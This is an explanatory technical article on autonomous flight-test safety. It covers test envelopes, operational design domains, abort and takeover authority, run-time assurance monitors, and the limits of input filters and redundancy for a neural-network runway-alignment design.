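# Conditions outside foreseeable operating conditions in autonomous flight tests: detection, pilot takeover and test termination

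## How a flight test plan sets limits and assigns the power to stop

A flight test is a flight that a team makes to find out how an aircraft, or one part of it, behaves. In an autonomous flight test, the team tests software that takes in sensor readings, selects an action and moves the controls without a pilot making each input. Some of this software consists of explicit rules written by programmers, and some is machine-learned, meaning that a computer derived its behaviour from recorded data or from practice in simulation. In both cases, a written test plan states the conditions in which the team may fly and who may stop the flight.

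Many of these aircraft carry a crew, including a safety pilot who sits at an ordinary set of controls, watches the automation and takes control when needed. This is called a takeover. If nobody is aboard, the safety pilot works from a ground station. Engineers in a control room on the ground watch data that the aircraft transmits by radio and can call for the test to stop. A test conductor runs the test sequence and is usually the one who talks to the crew.

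These jobs are shifting, as Jeff Canclini, president of the Society of Flight Test Engineers, described at a 2026 safety workshop in Fort Worth, Texas (transcribed in the Flight Test Safety Committee's *Flight Test in Complex Domain The Human Performance Challenge*). He reported that at the Brazilian manufacturer Embraer, the test conductor executes automated manoeuvres while the pilot serves as a safety observer. Some uncrewed programmes run the whole evaluation from a control room, with no pilot on the team.

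The plan divides the work into test points, each of which is one manoeuvre at one stated condition, such as a level turn at 140 knots with a bank angle (wing tilt) of 30 degrees. A test card is a paper or on-screen sheet that sets out one or a few test points: the starting condition, the steps, the data wanted, the limits, and what to do if a limit is crossed. The crew and the control room work from the same card.

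Teams work up to the demanding test points gradually, which flight testers call build-up. A programme that wants steep turns at high speed starts with 15 degrees of bank at a moderate speed, compares the recorded response with the simulator's prediction, and takes the next step only if the two agree closely enough. Each point checks the model that the team will use to predict the next one, so an error should first appear as a small disagreement, well away from danger. This works if the aircraft's behaviour changes smoothly, but good agreement at 30 degrees gives no warning of an abrupt change between 30 and 35. Build-up also covers only the quantities that the team varies step by step. Four turns on one cool morning provide decent evidence about the effect of bank angle but almost none about the effect of temperature.

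### Three boundaries that need not coincide

Foreseeable operating conditions are the normal and abnormal conditions, known in advance, for which a system is designed and shown to be correct. They can be external, meaning circumstances the system may meet, or internal, meaning states within the system itself, such as a failed sensor. The term comes from aircraft approval. *Understanding the Overarching Properties* (Holloway, 2019) explains three properties that a working group of government and industry specialists proposed as sufficient grounds for approving a product for use on an aircraft. One of them, correctness, requires the product to meet its recorded intent under foreseeable operating conditions.

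The definition covers "all known" conditions, a phrase that Holloway says explicitly excludes anything beyond the knowledge of developers and regulators. A product can therefore have the property in full and still come with no assurance about a condition that nobody thought of. In listing the conditions, he warns against dismissing every circumstance that seems extremely improbable and against demanding an answer for everything anyone can imagine. He judges from history that underestimating the range of conditions is the greater danger. He also wants the list in writing, because an unwritten understanding may vary from person to person.

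The test envelope is the range of speeds, altitudes, attitudes, weather, configurations and locations in which a test plan allows the aircraft to fly. Each plan has its own envelope, which changes as the build-up proceeds.

An operational design domain is the set of conditions under which an automated or machine-learned function is meant to work. *Data-centric Operational Design Domain Characterization for Machine Learning-based Aeronautical Products*, by Kaakai, Adibhatla and colleagues, derives it from the top down. Designers first specify the conditions for the whole aircraft, then allocate all or part of them to each function and to each learned model within it. The parameters usually fall into three groups: the environment (temperature, wind, brightness), the operation of the aircraft (altitude, speed, attitude) and the health of the system (which failures it must tolerate).

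Foreseeable operating conditions, the test envelope and the controller's operational design domain can have different boundaries, as an invented example shows. A propeller aircraft has heated wings, and its designers have shown that it can fly through light icing, so light icing is a foreseeable operating condition. The test plan forbids flight in cloud, which puts icing outside the test envelope. The plan allows speeds of 120 to 160 knots, but the developers trained the learned controller only on simulated flights between 130 and 160, and its operational design domain begins at 130. At 125 knots in clear air, a human pilot may fly the aircraft, but nobody should engage the controller.

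An example from Kaakai and colleagues, a learned function for take-off, has a similar gap. The designers assign the function altitudes from 1,300 feet below sea level to 15,000 feet above it, but they restrict the learned model to sea level and above because too little take-off data exists from lower airfields. An aircraft at an airfield below sea level would be within the function's limits but outside the model's.

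An exception is a condition outside the foreseeable operating conditions or the test envelope, whether or not anyone has noticed it. Cloud would be an exception for the propeller aircraft, and the crew would see it coming, but other exceptions are harder to see.

### A test card and the hazard analysis behind it

The card below is for the same invented aircraft, with a safety pilot aboard and the learned controller flying a level turn. Its numbers are plausible but do not come from a real programme.

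| Quantity | Aim | Abort limit | Who or what watches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airspeed | 140 knots | Below 130 or above 150 knots | Safety pilot and control room |
| Height above ground | 6,000 feet | Below 5,000 or above 7,000 feet | Safety pilot and control room |
| Bank angle | 30 degrees | Above 40 degrees | Automatic monitor and safety pilot |
| Wind at test height | As light as possible | Above 20 knots | Control room, before each point |
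| Data link | Continuous | Any gap longer than 2 seconds | Control room and a cockpit warning light |

The limits come from the test hazard analysis, the part of the plan that lists each foreseen hazard with its causes, effects, precautions and emergency actions. An entry for this card could look like this.

| Line | Entry | Purpose of the line |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard | The aircraft rolls too far and enters a dive | Isolates one bad event for discussion |
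| Causes | Faulty controller command; false airspeed reading; strong gust | Shows which precautions the team needs |
| Effects | Structural damage; loss of aircraft and crew | Indicates how much precaution the risk justifies |
| Precautions | Build-up from 15 degrees in steps of 5; wind limit; height floor; automatic monitor at 40 degrees of bank | Supplies the limits on the card |
| Emergency actions | Safety pilot disconnects the controller, levels the wings and eases out of the dive; crew abandons the aircraft if it is still out of control at 2,500 feet | Gives the crew a drill to rehearse |

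The height floor on the test card is calculated from the analysis. Suppose the worst recovery in the simulator loses 1,500 feet, measured from the start of the unwanted roll, and the crew needs another 2,500 feet to get out. The team adds 1,000 feet for errors in the simulation, which puts the floor at 5,000 feet. If the team had underestimated the height lost in the recovery by more than that margin, the floor would be too low, and the crew could not tell this from the card.

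The data-link limit needs a similar calculation. At a roll rate of 15 degrees per second, an aircraft banked at 30 degrees reaches 60 degrees in two seconds. If the control room's screens freeze for that long, the engineers can do nothing about the roll. Even with a perfect link, they would have to recognise the problem, tell the pilot, and wait for the pilot to respond. The plan therefore assigns monitoring of the bank limit to people and equipment on board. The control room monitors quantities that change more slowly, and trends that a busy pilot could miss.

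The automatic monitor on the card is a simple form of run-time assurance, in which a trusted monitor checks an untrusted controller in flight and overrides or replaces its commands when they threaten a safety limit. Here the monitor would roll the wings towards level once the bank passed 40 degrees. The limit is 10 degrees above the target bank so that ordinary gusts do not trigger the monitor.

### Abort, test termination and flight termination

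An abort stops the manoeuvre or test point in progress and returns the aircraft to a safe flight condition. If the bank reaches 41 degrees, the safety pilot disconnects the controller and flies straight and level, and the team may well try the point again ten minutes later. Test termination ends the whole test and brings the aircraft home. The team would choose it if the controller broke the bank limit twice for no identifiable reason, or if the data link failed and did not recover. Flight termination deliberately ends the flight of an uncrewed aircraft, usually by destroying it or forcing it down, to protect people elsewhere. It requires dedicated equipment on the aircraft.

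Takeover and abort often happen together, but they are separate decisions. An uncrewed aircraft that loses its link may abort and fly home under its own automation without anyone taking over. If the plan permits, a safety pilot may take control, correct a small drift, and hand the aircraft back to the automation to finish the test point.

Programmes differ in how they assign these powers. In the invented plan, anyone responsible for watching a limit may call an abort, and the safety pilot and the automatic monitor may carry one out without approval. Nobody has to give a reason first, since a needless abort wastes only a few minutes and some fuel. Either the safety pilot or the test conductor may terminate the test, and neither can overrule the other's decision to stop. The plan has no flight termination because a crew is aboard. An uncrewed version would need it, and the plan would then assign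 the authority to command it to a range safety officer, who answers to the test range and has no stake in saving the programme's aircraft.

Military crews have two standard calls for stopping, "knock it off" and "terminate". Either call directs all aircraft to cease manoeuvring, according to *Knock-it-Off (KIO)/Terminate*, a page of US Navy training material that cites the Air Force's AFI 11-214. Crews typically reserve "knock it off" for safety of flight, for example when a formation nears the edge of its area or gets too close to cloud. They use "terminate" when they have met the objectives and have no more manoeuvres to fly. If danger is imminent, the person who sees it should give a directive call, which tells an aircraft what to do. The U.S. Air Force's *AFMAN11-214* (2022) also has a section on both calls in its general training rules.

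In Navy formation training, any member may make either call. The leader repeats it with the formation's call sign, and the wingman repeats it in turn, which confirms that everyone has heard. The leader then moves predictably to a safe attitude, typically straight and level.

A test team that borrows these words could confuse "terminate", the mildest radio call, with flight termination, the most drastic action available. The larger problem is that the training rules assume every cockpit has a human pilot who hears the call and stops. A learned controller does not respond to a radio call, so somebody has to disconnect it or send it a command. The plan therefore has to specify whether "knock it off" obliges the safety pilot to disconnect, or only to halt the manoeuvre and leave the automation flying level.

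### Measured and unmeasured conditions

Let *x* be the quantities that the team measures and limits, which on the invented card are airspeed, height, bank angle, wind and the state of the data link. Let *z* be everything else that affects whether the flight is safe, such as air temperature, moisture in a sensor, or a software change in another onboard computer. Let *X* be the set of permitted values of *x*. Everyone who watches the flight by the card checks only whether *x* is in *X*, but whether the controller behaves properly depends on both *x* and *z*.

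The check gives the same result for two flights with identical *x* and different *z*, even if one is safe and the other is heading for an accident. During build-up, *z* had some ordinary value, which probably nobody wrote down. If *z* later moves far from that value while *x* stays inside *X*, every reading on the card remains normal and the exception goes unnoticed.

The hidden change in *z* may eventually affect the aircraft enough that a measured quantity crosses its limit. Let *t₁* be the moment when *z* goes wrong, *t₂* the moment when *x* leaves *X*, and *t₃* the last moment at which recovery is possible. A person or device that watches only *x* has *t₃ − t₂* in which to detect, decide and act, however early *t₁* was. If *x* leaves *X* after *t₃*, the alarm comes too late for recovery. Tighter limits make *t₂* earlier but cause more needless aborts. Somebody has to observe part of *z*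 to detect the problem near *t₁*.

An alert person sometimes notices unmeasured conditions, meaning those that the team's instruments and limits don't cover, but this is not much to rely on. A safety pilot aboard can feel a vibration or notice haze that the test card doesn't mention. A remote pilot has fewer such clues.

Kaakai and colleagues give an example, again from the learned take-off function. They specify its domain by altitude and Mach number (the aircraft's speed divided by the local speed of sound). Sound travels faster in warm air, so an aircraft in warmer air than the training data covered has a lower Mach number at the same true speed. In their illustration, the function treats a point that belongs at Mach 0.3 and 14,000 feet as if it were at Mach 0.225 and the same altitude. Both Mach numbers are permissible. The error arises solely because the specification omits air temperature,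 which is the *z* here.

The figures are illustrative. Temperature alone would shift the Mach number that far only if the air were about 78 per cent hotter on the absolute scale, which will not happen at any airfield. At that height, air 30 °C warmer than standard would lower the Mach number from 0.300 to about 0.284. The mechanism is sound, but whether an error of that size matters depends on the function.

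Kaakai and colleagues call such data "novelty", meaning data inside the stated domain that would lie outside it if the designers had included one more parameter. Monitoring in operation may fail to detect it, because if the designers had been able to recognise the condition in flight, they would have made it a parameter to begin with. A partial exception is that the model's output may go out of range, in which case a monitor on the output can switch to another function. Otherwise, designers need to search more thoroughly during development for the parameters that matter. A Federal Aviation Administration report on a neural network for runway alignment addresses the same problem.

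A false measurement can also pass the check. In another of the paper's examples, a scaling error turns an altitude of 20,000 feet into 2,000 feet, which is an acceptable value for take-off. The quantity is on the list and has a limit, but the model receives the wrong number. In the terms used here, the check applies to the reported *x*, and the error in the report is part of *z*. This case is easier to guard against, at least in principle, because engineers can compare the reading with one from a different kind of sensor, as Kaakai and colleagues recommend.

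### The Defense Department's guidance on limits and intervention

The US Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) advises military test teams on vehicles that act without continuous human control, on land, in water, in the air or in space. The guidance is not binding and does not cover organisational roles and responsibilities, so the decision about who may call an abort is left to each programme's plan.

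The department describes a trained operator as an independent layer of protection, and says that without one, responsibility for safety moves to designers, developers and testers. It adds that testing may have to start before anyone fully understands the system's hazards. According to the department, the problem gets worse when human oversight is remote or time-lagged, when operators don't fully understand the system's behaviour or how to control it, and when developers add safety monitors late instead of building them in from the start. A flight test in which control room staff monitor a learned controller over a radio link could meet several of these conditions at once.

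The glossary distinguishes three arrangements. With a human in the loop, the system relies on a person's judgement to operate, as a remotely piloted vehicle relies on its operator. A human on the loop supervises a system that runs by itself and can shut it down. With a human out of the loop, the system needs no human input or oversight. A safety pilot is on the loop during a learned manoeuvre, but has to enter the loop and take control within seconds if something goes wrong. For such moments, the department recommends that the testers' interface include a way to take manual control, and it lists emergency stop buttons and interlocks as possible safety features. It also suggests using the interface to inject faults and altered sensor readings, but concedes that injected events may not be as complex as real ones.

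The department's main technical answer is run-time assurance, which it describes as a deterministic "wrapper" around the autonomy under test. The wrapper monitors performance, detects anomalies, and has the authority to guide the vehicle to a fail-safe condition. The department claims that this method makes it possible to explore complex behaviour without the risk of catastrophic failure, among other benefits. But it also lists limitations, and describes defining the safety boundary, which has many dimensions, and checking it in real time as a significant challenge.

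This limitation weakens the claim, because a wrapper can enforce only a boundary that somebody has defined, using quantities that the aircraft measures. It can check *x* quickly and continuously, and on the invented card it would save the second or two that a pilot needs to react to a steep roll. It cannot respond to a dangerous temperature if no one has included temperature among its limits. Anomaly detection could help somewhat, since an unmeasured condition may leave a faint pattern in the measured data before any measurement exceeds its limit. However, the department notes that such detection may itself use machine learning. The team would then also have to verify that learned part of the trusted monitor.

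Another method in the guidebook, "cognitive instrumentation", addresses the gap more directly. It records the autonomous system's sensor readings, its internal representation of the surroundings, the path to each decision and areas of high uncertainty during a test. This makes some of what was *z* available to the team, and it could become *x* if someone can set a sensible limit on it. The department warns that the volume of data may be overwhelming and that AI components may still be hard to understand. Control room staff who already watch dozens of traces would need software to pick out the few that matter.

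### Hazards with no broken part

Canclini's talk at the 2026 workshop addressed a weakness at an earlier stage, in how teams find hazards. He named three traditional tools: failure modes and effects analysis, which works through what happens when each component fails; the risk matrix, which ranks hazards by likelihood and severity; and the test hazard analysis. According to the Flight Test Safety Committee transcript, he argued that all three remain extremely valuable for behaviour that people understand, but that teams struggle to use them to discover hazards that come from interactions between elements that are all functioning as designed.

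Canclini used the Cynefin framework, which sorts problems by how well people can know cause and effect. In its "complicated" domain, analysis can find the links between cause and effect, sometimes with the help of statistics. In the "complex" domain, the links may become clear only after the event. He listed four marks of complex systems: properties that emerge from simple interactions, outputs out of proportion to inputs, large effects from small changes in the design or the manoeuvre, and hazards that arise without a failure. The second and third are a problem for build-up, which relies on a small step having a small effect.

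The invented aircraft can illustrate a hazard that occurs without a component failure. The learned controller banks to follow a turn, and a gust pushes the bank past 40 degrees. The monitor rolls the wings towards level and then gives control back. The aircraft has drifted off its path in the meantime, so the controller banks harder to regain it and triggers the monitor again. The aircraft keeps rolling back and forth, which neither design team intended, although both components are working as designed. An analysis that covers only a controller failure and a monitor failure, each on its own, would miss this hazard.

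Once somebody has thought of the rolling motion, the traditional form can record this interaction hazard with its cause, its effect and a precaution, such as keeping the controller disconnected after the first intervention. Canclini's own example of emergence, flutter, supports this reading. Flutter is a destructive vibration that arises when airflow, structural stiffness and mass interact, and flight testers have planned for it for decades. The form is weaker at prompting people to find such hazards. The argument is convincing on that narrower point, although the talk included no count of hazards missed or found by either kind of method.

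Among newer tools, he mentioned system-theoretic hazard analysis, which covers unsafe control actions as well as broken parts, and "knowledge boundary" methods. These methods use several models together to monitor how far the aircraft has strayed from what the team knows, whereas older practice monitors single quantities such as angle of attack or stress. In effect, they set a limit on how unfamiliar the flight can become, but that limit still depends on which measurements feed the models.

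He also described a different attitude to limits at Anduril, a US defence company he had recently visited. For its uncrewed aircraft, he reported, testing is the main way to discover how the system behaves, and losing hardware is sometimes acceptable. This is one speaker's summary of a briefing. Under an earlier talk, Canclini's *Navigating the Evolving Landscape of Flight Test Safety*, the committee asks readers to treat workshop presentations as background material, not as corporate releases. If the summary is accurate, such a programme can accept exceptions that a crewed test could not. Protecting people on the ground then depends more on where the aircraft flies and on flight termination.

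Canclini mainly proposed better and more consistent training for flight test engineers, through voluntary standards that his society promotes. He considers uneven training a source of risk in itself, which is plausible if noticing a hazard missing from the analysis depends on who takes part. When an audience member asked how a team can ensure that it tests a complex system adequately, he said he did not have an answer, recommended system-theoretic analysis among other things, and called for more research.

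## A neural network for runway alignment: which unfamiliar inputs can be caught

In the take-off example, the missing air temperature is a single number that designers could add to the specification. A camera image consists of thousands of numbers, and nobody can write a range for each one that separates a usable picture of a runway from a misleading one. *Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System* (Paul, Prince and colleagues, 2026) addresses this harder case. The team, from three GE organisations, designed a hypothetical system that aligns an aircraft with the runway centreline after touchdown, and set out the arguments an applicant would need to get it approved. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) sponsored the work, but it is a design study, not FAA policy, and nobody has flown the system.

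### Three cameras and 128 numbers

The design has one camera on the nose and one on each wing. Each camera feeds its own perception subsystem, which contains an input filter and a neural network (a learned function built from layers of simple arithmetic units). The filter is meant to block any image that is off-nominal, meaning abnormal compared with the training data. For each image that passes, the network calculates the aircraft's sideways distance from the centreline and the angle between its nose and the centreline. A flight management system uses the results from all three subsystems to calculate a correction, then sends commands to the autopilot.

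Paul and colleagues consider two versions, one with a human who can override the autopilot and one without. They treat a failure as potentially catastrophic in both and assume development assurance level A, the level for catastrophic failures.

The network is a public model that other researchers trained on images from a flight simulator. The images show one runway from a camera on the right wing of a simulated Cessna 208B, in the morning, in the afternoon, at night and under overcast skies. Software first crops out the sky and the aircraft's nose and converts each image to 128 by 256 grey pixels. It then divides the image into 128 square boxes of 256 pixels each and keeps only the average of the 16 brightest pixels in each box, so the network's input is 128 numbers.

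The network's accuracy depended heavily on lighting. A network trained only on morning images had an error score of 2.3 on other morning images and 103.4 on night images (the score combines the squared errors in position and angle). Training on all four conditions reduced the night score to 15.7, which was still four to six times the scores for the other three conditions (2.7 to 3.7), even though the training data included about 45,000 night images, slightly more than for any other condition. A network can therefore perform poorly in a condition that is well represented in its training data, and a filter for unfamiliar images would not detect this.

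A second runway or a real camera would be unfamiliar to this network, because all its data came from one simulated runway. The networks for the nose and left-wing cameras would need their own data.

### Intent, correctness and innocuity

Conventional approval of aircraft software depends heavily on tracing each requirement to the part of the program that fulfils it. Engineers can't do this with a neural network, because no identifiable part of it corresponds to a given requirement. The FAA and NASA are therefore considering the three Overarching Properties as the basis for another route to approval. Daw and Holloway's *From Skepticism to Understanding* gives the exact wording of the properties, which are paraphrased below.

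| Property | What the applicant must show |
|---|---|
| Intent | The written record of what the product should do is correct and complete compared with what the stakeholders want |
| Correctness | The product does what the record requires, under foreseeable operating conditions |
| Innocuity | Any part of the product that the record does not require has no unacceptable impact, meaning none that compromises the safety assessment |

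Paul and colleagues' sample requirement for the runway system's perception subsystem is an example of how intent can fail. It requires the subsystem to compute the angle between the aircraft's centreline and the runway's, but does not mention the sideways distance, which the flight management system also needs. A network could meet this requirement perfectly while the aircraft rolled parallel to the runway's centreline and ten metres to one side.

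Correctness is required only under foreseeable operating conditions because no applicant could demonstrate it under all conditions. The record of those conditions determines which images engineers use to test the network. If the record covers only dry runways in daylight, a good test result supports a claim about those conditions but provides no evidence about snow.

Innocuity is the hardest of the three for a neural network. In ordinary software, an engineer can find code that no requirement calls for and check what it does. As a substitute, Paul and colleagues ask engineers to list every way the network and its filter could contribute to an unacceptable impact, and to address each with a requirement on either that component or the equipment downstream. They conclude that no part of the component can then cause such an impact. This follows only if the list of failure conditions is complete,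 and they concede in a footnote that completeness is hard to prove mathematically for non-deterministic systems in real-world environments. The argument helps engineers organise known failures but doesn't identify unknown ones.

### From agreed conditions to training data

Paul and colleagues assign the job of defining the foreseeable operating conditions to a hierarchy that includes the customer, internal stakeholders, safety engineers, system engineers, AI engineers and representatives of the regulator. These groups specify, audit and agree on the conditions at different levels of detail. For instance, a customer might be satisfied with "landings in daylight", while the AI engineers would need to know the lowest sun angle and whether the runway may be wet.

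The agreed conditions then shape two sets of data. Developers use the first to train and tune the network, and a separate qualification activity uses the second to verify the finished component. Both sets must be statistically representative of the conditions, and neither activity may use the other's data. If the developers knew the qualification images, they could produce a network that did well on those images but poorly on others.

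Separating the data in this way prevents one kind of self-deception but does not reveal conditions that everyone overlooked. If they all forgot wet runways when they agreed on the conditions, both teams would independently collect dry-runway images, and the network would pass. The same weakness affects the sample requirement on training data, which calls for variations of every known, non-adversarial kind that can affect the network's output. Paul and colleagues call this requirement notional and leave its quality outside their scope.

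### Ordinary images with wrong answers

The study concedes that, for most practical purposes, the foreseeable operating conditions of such a network are unbounded. This is compatible with the definition, which covers only known conditions, because a known condition can vary endlessly. Low sun, for example, may be an agreed condition, but it can occur with any combination of sun angle, haze, tyre marks and puddles, and the training data contains only a sample of these combinations.

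A network can therefore receive a nominal image that was not in its training data and calculate a wrong position from it. The filter passes the image because nothing about it is abnormal. Nothing else in the perception subsystem can catch the error, because all the subsystem's information about runways comes from its training data. Paul and colleagues regard an occasional wrong answer as acceptable for a learned model, in the sense that nobody expects perfect accuracy, but they classify it as a failure condition if it can lead to a failure at a higher level.

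Such an image is not necessarily an exception in the sense used here. The aircraft may be inside its test envelope, in foreseen conditions, with every quantity on the test card within limits.

What the rest of the aircraft can do depends on how far the problem gets.

| Situation | Possible example | Output of the subsystem | What can happen downstream |
|---|---|---|---|
| The filter rejects the input | A new camera calibration alters every image | None | The flight management system uses the other two subsystems, if they still work |
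| The filter accepts an unfamiliar input | A bright reflection on a wet runway | A position and angle, which may be right or wrong | Nothing, unless the result conflicts with other information |
| Downstream equipment can detect the error | Dirt on one lens shifts one result | A result that differs from the others | The flight management system can discard the result or announce a failure |

Rejecting a bad input is safer than using it only if something else can steer the aircraft. The study's hazard assessment lists as a failure condition a filter that blocks unfamiliar data and leaves the network without an output. It rates the loss of data from all three subsystems as catastrophic, the same as misleading data from all three. A stricter filter would reduce the number of wrong outputs but increase the number of missing ones. One question Paul and colleagues leave open is how to define "off-nominal"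 for complex inputs such as images so that engineers can design an effective filter.

### The ten-cycle rule

The subsystem cannot catch its own plausible errors. Paul and colleagues therefore require the flight management system to announce a failure to determine lateral position when the results from all three subsystems disagree for 10 consecutive calculation cycles. Waiting for 10 cycles avoids raising an alarm every time a shadow or bump disrupts a few images, but the aircraft keeps rolling in the meantime.

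An aircraft rolling at speed *v* covers 10*v*/*f* before the announcement if the system runs at *f* cycles per second. Paul and colleagues give neither *f* nor *v*. For illustration, the table below uses an assumed constant speed of 60 knots (about 31 metres per second), with the nose pointing 3 degrees away from the runway direction.

| Assumed cycle rate | Time for 10 cycles | Distance rolled | Sideways drift |
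|---|---|---|---|
| 20 per second | 0.5 seconds | 15 metres | 0.8 metres |
| 10 per second | 1 second | 31 metres | 1.6 metres |
| 1 per second | 10 seconds | 309 metres | 16 metres |

The delay is tolerable at 10 or 20 cycles per second. At one cycle per second, the rate at which the researchers recorded the training images, an aircraft that started on the centreline of a 30-metre-wide runway would leave the pavement before the announcement. The last row somewhat overstates the distance because a real aircraft would be braking.

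The disagreements must also be consecutive. If the results disagree for nine cycles, agree once by chance and disagree for nine more, the count restarts and the system announces nothing, even though the results disagreed in 18 of the 19 cycles.

A test team would have to settle several other details before using the rule. It would need a tolerance, since three networks never produce exactly the same number. It would also have to decide which results the autopilot follows during the ten cycles. In the version that nobody can override, an announcement is useful only if another function responds to it, perhaps by braking in a straight line. Paul and colleagues present the three-way redundancy as a simple notional example, so it would be unfair to judge it as a finished design.

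### When all three cameras are wrong together

The comparison detects disagreement between the networks, but results that agree can still be wrong. In the next illustration, the aircraft is exactly on the centreline, and the figures are the distances to the right of it that the three networks calculate. "All three disagree" means that no two results are within the assumed tolerance of half a metre of each other.

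| Case | Nose | Left wing | Right wing | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One network is wrong | 0.1 m | 0.0 m | 4.0 m | No announcement; the system could discard the odd result |
| The networks err in different ways | −3.0 m | 1.0 m | 4.0 m | Announcement after 10 cycles |
| Glare affects all three alike | 3.9 m | 4.0 m | 4.1 m | No announcement; the aircraft steers 4 metres to the left |

In the glare case, a low sun ahead of the aircraft produces a bright streak on the wet surface, 4 metres to the left of the painted centreline. All three networks respond to the streak as if it were the centreline. The image processing described above could make this error more likely. It keeps only the brightest sixteenth of the pixels in each box, so a reflection covering a sixteenth of a box can alone determine that box's value.

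The three input filters offer little protection here because they all receive nearly the same scene. If the glare is strong enough to look abnormal, all three may reject the input, leaving the aircraft without steering information. With slightly weaker glare, all three may accept the input and the networks may agree on the wrong position. The hazard assessment rates both outcomes as catastrophic.

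Even a small share of errors with common causes can also greatly reduce the benefit of redundancy. As an invented example, suppose that each of three networks has a one-in-a-thousand chance of a serious error during a landing. If the errors are independent, all three networks are wrong together in one landing in a billion. If 5 per cent of each network's errors come from causes that affect all three, those causes alone make them wrong together in one landing in 20,000.

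Glare is only one such cause. Networks trained on similar images may have the same blind spots, and a fault in processing software common to all three cameras would corrupt every image in the same way. Daw and Holloway reproduce a definition of safety assessment that includes evaluating potential common modes, which are failures of this type. Paul and colleagues do not evaluate common modes for their three subsystems, and without that evaluation the redundancy argument would be hard to accept at level A.

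A different kind of sensor would help more than a fourth camera. Satellite positioning, for example, does not depend on light. In Paul and colleagues' functional flow, the flight management system combines the camera results with other sensor information to produce steering commands, but their disagreement rule compares only the three camera-based inputs. In the version with a human supervisor, the pilot's own view of the runway is another partly independent check, although glare that affects the cameras may also dazzle the pilot.

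### Europe's operational design domains

European regulators and researchers have put more emphasis on specifying where a learned function may operate and checking this in flight. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) distinguishes the operational domain of the whole system from the operational design domain of the learned component. Werner, Christensen and colleagues (2026) write in *Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation* that the operational design domain must be more detailed, because developers use it to select training data, to check that the data is complete and representative, and to define what the component does with data outside the training distribution. They add that EASA sets these objectives without specifying tools or methods for meeting them.

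The rules are still being developed. The Czech CAA's *Uveřejnění EASA NPA 2025-07* (2025) states that EASA published proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation for comment on 10 November 2025. Aviación al Día's *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation* (2025) reported that a second proposal, planned for 2026, would complete the rulemaking task.

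Stefani (2026) points out that EASA's current guidelines require applicants to demonstrate that the operational design domain is complete. This is hard if the conditions are unbounded, because the data can cover the full range of every listed parameter and still miss one that nobody listed, such as the air temperature in the take-off example.

Christensen, Köster and colleagues (2026), in *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data*, accept that experts often produce incomplete descriptions. Experts can usually state the range of each parameter, but the ways in which parameters depend on each other, especially where weather is involved, are almost impossible to define beforehand. The researchers, from the German Aerospace Center (DLR), therefore construct the domain from recorded data. Each recorded condition *xᵢ* gets a bell-shaped function *αᵢ(x)*, which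 equals 1 at that condition and falls towards 0 with distance from it. The functions combine as follows:

*α(x) = 1 − (1 − α₁(x))(1 − α₂(x)) … (1 − α_N(x))*

A new condition *x* is inside the domain if *α(x)* reaches a chosen threshold. If two recorded flights each contribute 0.6, *α(x)* is 1 − 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.84, which passes a threshold of 0.7 that neither flight would reach alone. The method can leave gaps in the middle of the domain. If the data comes only from cold, calm days and hot, windy ones, a hot, calm day may fall outside, whereas separate limits on temperature and wind would let it in. Like a hand-written list, the method cannot account for a parameter nobody recorded.

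DLR researchers Torens, Jünger and colleagues (2023), in *Ensuring Safety of Machine Learning Components Using Operational Design Domain*, also tried monitoring in the air. They checked during flight whether conditions stayed within the domain of a camera-based detector that finds people on the ground. They reported that the monitoring reduced misdetections in flight tests. *Assurance Strategies for Safe AI Operation* (Torens and Gupta, 2025) describes a simulator that generates rain, snow, fog and different daylight, so that developers can test a function at the edges of its domain without waiting for those conditions to occur.

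### How much the monitors catch

A French experiment comes closest to the runway problem. In *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026) trained a network to find the runway in images from the landing approach and added three monitors. The first checks whether the aircraft's position and attitude are within the specified approach path. The second calculates four properties of each image, such as brightness and the amount of edges, and rejects images whose values are extreme compared with those of the training images. This monitor was inspired by *Runtime monitoring of operational design domain to safeguard machine learning components* (Torens, Jünger and colleagues, 2025) and is the closest equivalent to the input filter in the GE design. The third examines numbers inside the network after it has processed the image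 and rejects patterns unlike those that accompanied correct detections in training.

The team tested them on 2,212 synthetic images of 79 runways absent from the training data. The network erred on about a fifth of the images. The first two columns of results below are percentages of all images, and the last column is calculated from the published figures.

| Monitor | Wrong results rejected | Correct results rejected | Error rate among accepted images |
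|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 20.2% |
| Position and attitude | 4.6% | 15.9% | 19.6% |
| Image properties | 4.1% | 15.0% | 19.9% |
| Numbers inside the network | 4.0% | 6.6% | 18.1% |
| All three | 9.7% | 31.1% | 17.7% |

Together, the monitors rejected 48 per cent of the images that led to errors. But they also rejected 41 per cent of all images (last column), so discarding the same number at random would have removed 41 per cent of the errors. An image that passed all three monitors was almost as likely to give a wrong result as an unmonitored image. However, the position monitor is meant to enforce a limit, not to predict errors, and Dario and colleagues chose simple methods to illustrate each type of monitor. They consider the loss of availability too great for deployment in safety-critical systems.

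The image-property monitor generally did much better on deliberately spoiled images, but the monitor inside the network did not. With heavy digital noise, the network failed on 82 per cent of images. The monitor inside the network caught only about 6 per cent of those failures, while the image-property monitor caught them all. The image-property monitor also rejected every image that the network had processed correctly, which is reasonable when a camera is that noisy. But with a moderate frosted-glass blur, the network failed on 39 per cent of images, and the image-property monitor missed about 85 per cent of those failures. The blur presumably left the four properties close to their normal values while obscuring details the network needed.

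The written domain requires clear daylight and excludes fog, but the dataset contains no weather information, so the domain monitor could check only position and attitude. It would therefore accept an aircraft on a perfect approach in thick fog. A domain monitor can reliably detect that a measured parameter has left its range, and an image monitor can detect many large changes in an image. Neither can detect a forbidden condition that no sensor or image property captures, or an error on an image that is normal in every measured respect.

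Checking results over time for implausible changes, such as a runway that suddenly disappears, could catch some of these errors. Dario and colleagues list this approach but did not test it. In the glare illustration, if the streak appears suddenly, all three networks' estimates of the aircraft's position shift 4 metres sideways within a tenth of a second. That would require a sideways speed of 40 metres per second from an aircraft rolling at 31. A simple check could reject this jump even though the three results agree. If the streak instead drifts slowly away from the painted line as the aircraft rolls, the change looks like ordinary movement and passes the check.

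## An autonomous helicopter choosing where to land: the AACUS flight tests

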